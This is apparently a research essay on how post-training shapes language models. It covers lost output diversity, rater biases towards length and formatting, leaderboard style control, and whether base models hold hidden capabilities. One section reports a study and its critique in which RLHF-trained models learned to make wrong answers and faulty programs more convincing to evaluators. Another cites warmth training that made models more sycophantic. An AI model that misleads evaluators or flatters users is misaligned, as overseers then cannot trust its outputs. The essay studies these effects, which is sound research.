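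Public checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B, an open assistant, let researchers measure how much variety verbalized sampling recovers at each stage of training. The base model's diversity score on poems was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and to 10.8% after DPO, less than a quarter of the base model's. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30%, about two thirds of the base model's.

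Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers, whether or not the prompt also asks for their probabilities. In the same work, people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, a plain request for several jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, while the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6%.

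### Length, formatting and favoured words

Raters also have more specific preferences, which could help explain why answers are long, use many lists and repeat certain words. A general taste for typical text would explain only why answers are uniform. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that five to ten simple concepts account for much of what raters favour in six preference datasets. One example is an answer in several paragraphs with headers. A later version of the work, *What's In My Human Feedback?*, reached a similar conclusion with seven datasets.

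*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measures some of these preferences using 29,347 responses from PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people saw up to four models answer the same prompt and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The figures below compare answers to the same prompt, controlling for the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen.

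| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association, although participants had been asked to rate the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, not length. They also judged longer answers to be more factual, so someone who wanted facts could end up favoring longer answers.

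Some of this may not be bias, because the longer answers may have contained more facts. When participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation, the association with length fell to 1.84 points. The median answer was also only 57 words long. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of participants explicitly asked for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% asked for shorter ones. A preference for 80 words over 50 is weak evidence that people prefer 800 over 500, but a reward model that learns from short answers that longer is better may apply this to long ones.

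Other preference data have much less length bias. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Training could still magnify this gap of under 2% enough to matter, but only if the reward model learns to treat length as a cause of the preference.

The evidence on favoured words is weaker. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) first had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3.

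Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants saw pairs of abstracts of about the same length and content, one with many of the assistant's favoured words and one with few, and chose one from each pair. Of the 4,039 choices left after Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 52.4% were for the abstract with more of the favoured words.

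If that preference is real, training could turn it into a strong habit. By the formula for majorities, a 52.4% preference becomes 72% when β is 0.1 and 99.99% when β is 0.01. But Juzek and Ward's main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made many choices and each pair of abstracts came up many times. Their second analysis allows for this repetition and gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is one and a half standard errors above an even split, so chance could easily explain it.

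The word "nuanced" is a further problem. It had the largest increase between the base model and the assistant, yet participants chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word. By 2025 they may have learned to recognise the word as a mark of AI writing, while Meta's earlier raters may have liked it. Typicality bias doesn't explain the increase well either, because it favours text that is already probable under a base model, and this base model hardly ever used the word. Instruction tuning on answers by other assistants could have introduced it. The Llama comparison can't show which stage was responsible, because Meta has not released a checkpoint from between instruction tuning and preference training.

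### Does tuning always make answers more alike?

Where developers do release such checkpoints, the stage that narrows output the most differs between models. Yang and colleagues found that, on story writing, instruction tuning cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, DPO made the larger cut, at 25.6% compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning. However, instruction tuning does not inevitably reduce variety.

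*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, then C = Σ p(a)². The ratio R is the model's C divided by the C of the people it should imitate. The model's answers are too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

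Suppose 90% of people answer yes and 10% no, so their C is 0.82. A model that has learned 99% and 1% has a C of 0.98 and an R of 1.2. A model that has learned 70% and 30% has a C of 0.58 and an R of 0.71. Either error can arise from too little training data. If b is the average error in the model's probabilities over repeated training runs, the expected difference in C is

E[C_model] − C_people = variance + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a) · b(a)

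where p is the people's distribution and the variance is the total variance of the model's probabilities between runs. The first two terms can only make a model more uniform. The third is negative when the model underrates common answers, and it can outweigh the others.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families, which they trained further on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. At first, three were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen 3.5 2B, began closest to human variety, but a little training made it worse, raising its ratio on an American survey to 2.22 before it recovered. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

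They also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the models' programs were in structure. Before this training, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more uniform than the human solutions, and the two Qwen models wrote more varied ones. Training moved all four models towards the human level.

These experiments did not vary the number of people or models that wrote the training answers, and they measured opinions and program structure, not prose style. But they support the view that instruction tuning narrows an assistant's style because its example answers are narrow. With enough data, the model's variety approaches that of its examples, whether they come from thousands of people or from one chatbot. In preference training, more data does not restore variety in the same way. If β is below 1, the optimal model exaggerates the raters' preferences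 even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect reward model.

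## Does a fluent answer show that a model is capable?

A fluent answer is evidence of ability only if a weaker model would probably have failed to write it. If a strong model gives a fluent, plausible answer to some question 99% of the time and a weak one 98% of the time, such an answer hardly helps a reader tell them apart. Post-training makes this common, because it gives weak models the same polished style as strong ones. Easy questions have the same effect, because every good model can answer them. Readers who judge a model by conversation can therefore overestimate a weak one and underestimate a very strong one.

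### Small models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations and answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

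Standard tests gave a very different picture. Training on this broad collection improved none of the benchmark scores, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and it lowered some of them. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
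| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT question-and-answer pairs similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

The models could learn something about a task by imitation when the examples closely matched it, but from general conversation they mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, the LLaMA base model also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when answering a second time (83%). GPT-4 judged 57% of answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 98% after. One imitation model explained the difference between two machine learning methods with an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong.

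The crowd workers did notice some differences in substance. Their ratings soon levelled off as the amount of imitation data grew, but kept rising with the size of the base model. They did not judge programming, because Gudibande and colleagues left out requests that crowd workers could not reliably check.

The finding that imitation adds little skill is now dated, though the warning about raters has held up better. Instruction data and reasoning traces did raise Olmo 3's test scores when added in midtraining, but they came to nearly a hundred times as much text as the largest imitation set.

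### Convincing answers that are wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) investigated whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators, 35 readers and 10 programmers, saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

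RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their outputs more often. For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes on chatbot answers.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
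| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the outputs from after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. In the programming task, the model received a training reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests, which were much like the tests that evaluators wrote themselves. After training, its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator tried.

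The experiment had serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 before passing them to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

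This undermines the claim about RLHF more than the finding about people. A competent developer would not train a model on questions the model has no means of answering, so the experiment doesn't show that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead. But the evaluators could check answers against the story, and they still accepted far more wrong answers from a model rewarded only for plausibility. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

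### How far style moves the rankings

Public rankings of chatbots also depend on people's impressions. On the best-known ranking site, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site gives each model a strength s, chosen so that this formula fits the votes as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B )

Here σ is again the logistic function. In August 2024 the site's operators introduced "style control", which they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term for each of four features, namely length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

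P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + Σⱼ γⱼ · zⱼ )

For each feature f, z is the relative difference (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), which LMSYS then normalises. By this measure, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ far more than answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style weights γ together, so votes that answer length can explain do not raise a model's estimated strength.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and no other feature exceeded 0.031. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of normalised length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That advantage is modest in a single vote, but the models near the top were close together, and adjusting for these features moved some a long way. Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first.

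*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but in the full regression the weights for tone were small compared with the weight for length. The adjustment lowered the rank of models including an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta had customised that version to optimise for human preference, according to a statement from the site quoted by Willison (2025).

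The preference for length also appears on other platforms. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. With controls for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (May 2026) reported that in comparisons started from ordinary chats, voters also favoured the answer on the left and answers from the company whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena now corrects for both biases.

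Style control can also remove real differences in capability from the scores. A worked solution may be both longer and more often correct than a bare answer, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and correctness on the vote. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Adjusting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. If the extra thinking improved those answers, the adjustment penalised the model for a real strength.

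Replacing people with model judges doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4's ratings of the ChatGPT imitations followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

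### Does sounding human cost accuracy?

If style can vary independently of substance, training or selecting for a more human style might make a model less accurate. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found a related trade-off in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They had nine open models reply to social media posts in the style of particular users. For each post they generated 20 replies, then selected either the one a classifier rated least likely to be AI text or the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. Selecting for human-sounding text made the replies less similar in meaning to the real ones.

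That is not a loss of factual precision, because a user's real reply may be false or a joke, and a model can depart from it without making an error. More direct evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The instructions for making the responses warmer were to add empathy and a conversational tone while keeping every factual detail the same. Training for warmth still made the models less reliable and more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. A friendly manner can thus come with a real loss of accuracy.

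### Questions that are too easy

Conversation can also hide differences between good models. Most prompts on Scale AI's platform needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education to answer, and only 4% were reasoning tasks. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which lets the same model do more computation before it answers. Extended thinking helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give it an overall advantage. Arena likewise found that the most demanding 5.5% of its prompts separated models more sharply than its broader set of hard prompts did.

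If one model answers 99% of everyday questions correctly and another answers 99.5%, even a tester who checks every answer perfectly needs to ask each model about 2,400 questions before the difference reaches two standard errors. Someone who asks ten questions will probably see no mistakes from either.

A chat score can fall while ability rises. In the last training stage of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, its chat score fell while its mathematics score more than doubled.

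Results that OpenAI published in October 2026 show how much of a model's capability everyday questions can miss. An unreleased model received about 4,000 mathematics problems and solved or made significant progress on 372 of them, in 722 manuscripts. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI lists among the key results a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction.

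A request for a recipe or a polite email would not reveal this ability. The model's scores on OpenAI's own mathematics benchmarks had also stopped being informative because they had saturated. The company therefore turned to harder problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model succeeded on about 9% of the new problems. If a weaker model could solve none of them, a random sample of 50 would be enough to show the difference, since the stronger model would have about a 99% chance of solving at least one.

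Readers can misjudge a fluent proof, just as the evaluators misjudged the programs. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results then had versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A proof checked this way is much stronger evidence of ability than a persuasive essay, because the software rejects false steps however confidently they are written.

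A chat window does not prevent users from seeing what a model can do. Meta's Muse Spark helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window with its thinking mode on, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). These mathematicians brought hard problems and could judge the replies.

### What a fluent reply does establish

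A fluent, relevant reply shows that the model can use the language well and work out what the user wants, which are real abilities. The base models that Gudibande and colleagues started from often failed to follow instructions. The copies stayed on task, which made them more useful even though they contained no more knowledge.

A correct reply to a demanding request can show more about a model's capability than fluency does. If someone asks for a summary in exactly 50 words that mentions four given dates, a correct reply shows that the model can satisfy several constraints at once, and the user can check each one. A factual answer is stronger evidence when the reader can verify it and a weaker model would have been less likely to get it right.

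A single bad reply is also limited evidence, because a model that fails at a problem once may well solve it in a few more attempts.

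## What does it mean to say that the underlying model is more capable than the assistant?

The claim that the underlying model is more capable than the assistant can mean three things. It may mean that the base model does better than the assistant on some tasks when a user simply asks each model to do them. It may mean that the assistant's own network has abilities that it doesn't show by default but that a better prompt or more attempts would bring out. Or it may mean that post-training never creates an ability, so the base model could already do everything the assistant can. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another, but each can be true while the other two are false.

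Suppose a company makes three assistants from one base model and tests all four models on riddles and chess puzzles. These invented figures show the percentage each model solves with a plain request and with the best prompt anyone can find. For now, the best-prompt score will stand for what a model can do.

| Model | Riddles, plain request | Riddles, best prompt | Chess, plain request | Chess, best prompt |
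|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant A | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Assistant B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Assistant C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Assistant A is worse at riddles than the base model, but it has no hidden abilities, and it learned chess in post-training. Assistant B also learned chess in post-training, and it never does worse than the base model on a plain request. It does have a hidden ability, because a better prompt doubles its riddle score. Assistant C also never does worse than the base model on a plain request, and it has no hidden abilities. Post-training gave it no new ability, because the base model could already solve as many riddles with a good prompt.

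### The assistant as a character

Many people who believe that models have hidden abilities think of a base model as a simulator. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction no matter who wrote the text, so the model learns to continue an expert's paper expertly and a confused student's homework with the mistakes that student would make. A wrong answer may then show only that the model was imitating a writer who would get it wrong. Each prompt tests one such writer, and nobody can try every prompt to find the most capable one.

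*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact version. It treats a language model as a model of both the world and the process that turns events into training text, much as a camera turns a scene into pictures. A prompt is evidence about the state of the world, and the model predicts the text that would come next. The paper argues that fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, can supply evidence in the same way. The exact solution given earlier for preference training fits this view, since it has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model's probabilities as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

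The character a chatbot plays need not be fixed in advance. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. A person answering the questions should choose an object and stick to it. A chatbot instead makes each answer fit the earlier ones, so many objects remain possible and every answer rules some out. The researchers think a conversation narrows down the chatbot's character in the same way, though they do not claim that the network explicitly represents a set of characters.

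Before developers relied on post-training, they could get a rudimentary assistant by prompting a base model with example conversations (one early prompt used fourteen). In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that this assistant character was highly underspecified at first, and that models fill it in partly from what people write about language models. If so, a model may also have to infer how capable the assistant is, and could underestimate it. That last step is conjecture, but it would explain how an assistant could be less capable than the underlying model.

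In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea into a general account of assistants, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. They cite evidence that networks reuse features from pretraining. For example, a direction in the activations that separates the assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

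Assistants can still behave like base models outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template, it continued them as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format programmers use, and filled in the file's metadata instead of writing a poem.

However, post-training also changes what the model writes outside the assistant's turn. Marks, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one harmless and one about poisoning a city's water, and had the model finish the user's sentence. The model chose the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave both results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues therefore think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only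 conditioning.

The persona view treats the model as an author and the assistant as a character, so the model may have abilities the assistant does not show. An author can write a character who makes mistakes the author would not make, but cannot give a character a correct proof without being able to find one. If a character claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error or may not know better. Marks and colleagues think that when assistants miscount the letters in "strawberry", the network probably lacks the answer. If so, changing the character alone would not help.

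Sometimes habits from pretraining hide an ability. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son, and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Assistants have given the same answer to altered versions of the riddle where it is wrong. A model may be able to solve the altered version but still continue the familiar text. In that case the assistant has a hidden ability, but the base model has the same habit and might do no better.

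A popular cartoon draws the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, behind a friendly mask. It suggests that the network has goals of its own and only plays the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an opposite view, in which the network is like an operating system that simulates characters, and only the characters can have goals. Both views are about goals, and neither settles how much the network can do. Even a network without goals could have abilities that the assistant never displays.

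### Post-training as elicitation

In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published on Interconnects, Lambert makes a different argument, based on the work of building assistants. He argues that post-training works by "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". That would explain how companies improve assistants so much while keeping mostly the same base model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, attributed most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 to post-training. Lambert compares post-training to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine and then improve the car during the season.

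A base model, for example, is trained on a great deal of good and bad code. Marks and colleagues point out that it may be able to write good code but often produce something worse, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. Training it to write good code would then mostly change which kind of code it writes.

Elicitation in this sense need not be superficial. A Formula 1 car may be much faster at the end of a season than at the first race, on the same chassis, after months of engineering. One could describe the extra speed as the chassis's potential or as the team's creation, and lap times would not show which description is right. The same ambiguity affects the claim that post-training creates nothing. The biggest companies now devote a large share of their computing to post-training, which is hard to explain if it only changes the model's style. This does not prove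 that the model learned new abilities, though, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to generate attempts.

Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood whether post-training can teach a model new abilities. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. They think post-training probably can teach some new abilities, so the persona view does not depend on the claim that it teaches none.

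### Does one success in a thousand count?

A model does not have an ability just because it might succeed at a task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any answer that a language model could. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰, and nobody would say it has the ability to answer questions.

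A single failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability either. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in a badly lit room, and a model may likewise fail because of the prompt or the sampling method. Harding and Sharadin think that even reliable success with some prompt and sampling method isn't enough to show that a model has an ability, because the success may be a coincidence. For example, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition.

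They therefore require that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". They count a model as trying whenever the best explanation of its output is that it was directed at the task. Researchers can often test this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model has the ability if, under some set of conditions, its attempts reliably succeed across a range of questions, and outputs that are not attempts don't count against it.

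On this definition, preference training usually changes how often a model tries to do something without changing how likely it is to succeed when it tries. An assistant trained to refuse requests for hate speech still has the ability to write it. As evidence, Harding and Sharadin note that certain prompts get around such training, that a little further training undoes it, and that it changes the network little compared with pretraining. The last point is weaker now that post-training has grown so much. Their account also fits refusals better than failed proofs, because in a failed proof the model did try.

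Discarding the outputs that are not attempts can also overstate a model's ability. If it attempts only ten of a thousand questions and gets nine right, its success rate is 90%, perhaps because those ten were easy. Harding and Sharadin accept that such evidence is weak. They also consider a model trained so thoroughly not to attempt a task that no prompt could make it try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to call it able. Their possible remedy is to require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as that action.

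Other definitions are based on probability from the start. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a problem. Success is practically impossible below the lower threshold and reliable above the upper one. If the lower threshold is very small, a success rate of one in a thousand would fall between them and count as some ability, but not a stable one.

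Whether that is enough also depends on the rest of the system. At one success in a thousand, about 3,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. If a program can pick out the correct attempt, the network and the program together solve the problem fairly reliably, but without such a program the user has no way to choose among the 3,000 answers. Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling method as a background condition, but they suggest that a complex enough arrangement around a network amounts to a new model.

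Definitions differ on prompts too. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of questions and prompts, and counts a capability as present only if it survives small changes of wording. Suppose a model solves every problem when given one of twenty prompts, and none when given the other nineteen. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, it has the capability, provided its successes are real attempts. *The Master Key Hypothesis* would classify the capability as latent, meaning that prompting or changes to the model's activations can bring it out. It classifies a capability as absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

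Training can also reveal an ability the model already had. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model, so its success does not directly show what the original could do. But if fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training, they count that success as indirect evidence that the original had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of computing needed.

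### Elicitation and creation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training, and with a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more probable, and creates one if it adds previously unreachable behaviours to the set.

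The base model already produces some behaviours in ordinary use, and Li and Liu include much of instruction following, formatting and style among these. Other behaviours are rare but appear in a large enough sample. Training on a reward can make these rare behaviours common and raise a benchmark score sharply without, by their definition, creating anything. They ask for evidence of whether the base model could already produce the behaviour if given more attempts.

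Behaviours behind a barrier, by contrast, depend on a series of improbable steps. Suppose a solution needs ten successive steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds once in ten billion. If a program can check each step and let the model retry it, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. Training on these solutions could make them common, and Li and Liu would call that creation, since ordinary sampling would almost never find them.

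We therefore cannot tell from the training method alone whether it created a capability or amplified an existing one. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only amplify what the base model already does. Supervised fine-tuning can create a capability if its examples come from a stronger model, or from a search that the base model could not have completed alone.

This is clearer than a contrast between imitation and discovery, but the boundary still depends on what the budget allows. Li and Liu include search in the budget, so the ten-step solution would have been accessible before training if researchers had given the base model the same step checker. They also describe behaviours with a probability of exactly zero, which no training can amplify unless something else supplies examples. A standard language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so for real models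 this is a limiting case, and a budget is needed to define what counts as out of reach.

### Is there any capability without a budget?

The main objection to the phrase "underlying capability" is that it has no meaning until someone states how much prompting, sampling and training to allow. With unlimited attempts, even UNIFORM would eventually write a correct proof. With unlimited training, a weak model might learn almost anything its network is large enough to hold. If only a single plain request is allowed, only default behaviour counts, so the model can have no hidden ability.

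Li and Liu largely accept this. They say that what is accessible depends on the base model, the sampling method, how success is judged and the available computing. They conclude that a claim about capability should specify the mechanism behind a gain as well as the gain itself. Harding and Sharadin's account suggests a different reply. A model keeps an ability when the prompt changes, just as a person keeps the ability to spot forgeries when the lighting changes. On this view, the budget measures how hard the ability is to bring out. This reply works well for prompts but less well for sampling and training, where Harding and Sharadin also appeal to reliability and to how much training was needed.

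The objection is also weaker against comparisons than against absolute claims. If one model beats another at every reasonable budget, it is the more capable of the two, and we don't have to choose a budget to say so. But the ranking can change with the budget. Suppose one model always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5% chance on every problem. The first is far ahead on a single attempt. After 18 attempts per problem, the second has solved slightly more problems at least once, and after 100 it has solved over 99% of them.

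The claim that the base model does better on a plain request already specifies how much elicitation is allowed. The claim of hidden ability needs a stated limit on elicitation, and is most useful when a user or developer could realistically work within that limit. The claim that post-training creates nothing depends most on the limit chosen. If the base model in the invented example could solve a chess puzzle once in 10,000 attempts, it would almost certainly fail a test that allowed 100 attempts, and Assistant A's skill at such puzzles would count as new. In a test that allowed 100,000 attempts, the base model would almost certainly succeed at least once, so the same skill would count as old.

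## How much does post-training add to what pretraining taught?

The best-known answer, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *LIMA*, is that post-training adds little beyond a way of answering. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If they were right, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

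Later work sometimes states the idea more strongly. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, so pretraining sets the ceiling on performance. The first claim is true by definition, because eliciting a capability means bringing out one that is already there. The second follows only if post-training cannot also teach new capabilities.

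### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 requests with answers. They selected 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing dataset. The requests varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. The resulting model, LIMA, had no preference training.

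Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in the other 57% of comparisons between the two.

LIMA often lost track of longer conversations, since none of its fine-tuning examples had more than one turn. Adding 30 sample conversations to the fine-tuning data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty conversations can hardly have taught the model to follow a dialogue from scratch, so it had probably learned most of that skill in pretraining.

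The comparison with other assistants is weaker evidence. Four of the five had different base models, so differences in pretraining may explain why LIMA beat DaVinci003 and lost to GPT-4. The fifth, Alpaca 65B, shared LIMA's base model. LIMA's answers usually beat Alpaca's, even though Alpaca had trained on 52,000 examples, which suggests that the quality of the examples matters more than the number.

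A bigger problem is that the crowd workers rated chat answers by overall impression, as did the raters who overrated small imitations of ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues ran no benchmarks of mathematics or reasoning. LIMA showed that 1,000 examples can teach a model the assistant's manner, but it did not show how many a model needs to become good at a difficult task.

### Skills that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took up that question using tests with right answers. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time, with up to 10,000 examples. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

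P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The law must fail eventually, because no score can exceed 100%, but it fitted well over the tested range.

GPT-4o then sorted the Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of error. The models had fixed most of their formatting errors after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts for style, but their reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew.

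Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of school mathematics. The LIMA copy scored 14.7% on the GSM8K mathematics test, and the mathematics copy scored 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. So the method that had supported the hypothesis could favour a model that was usually wrong.

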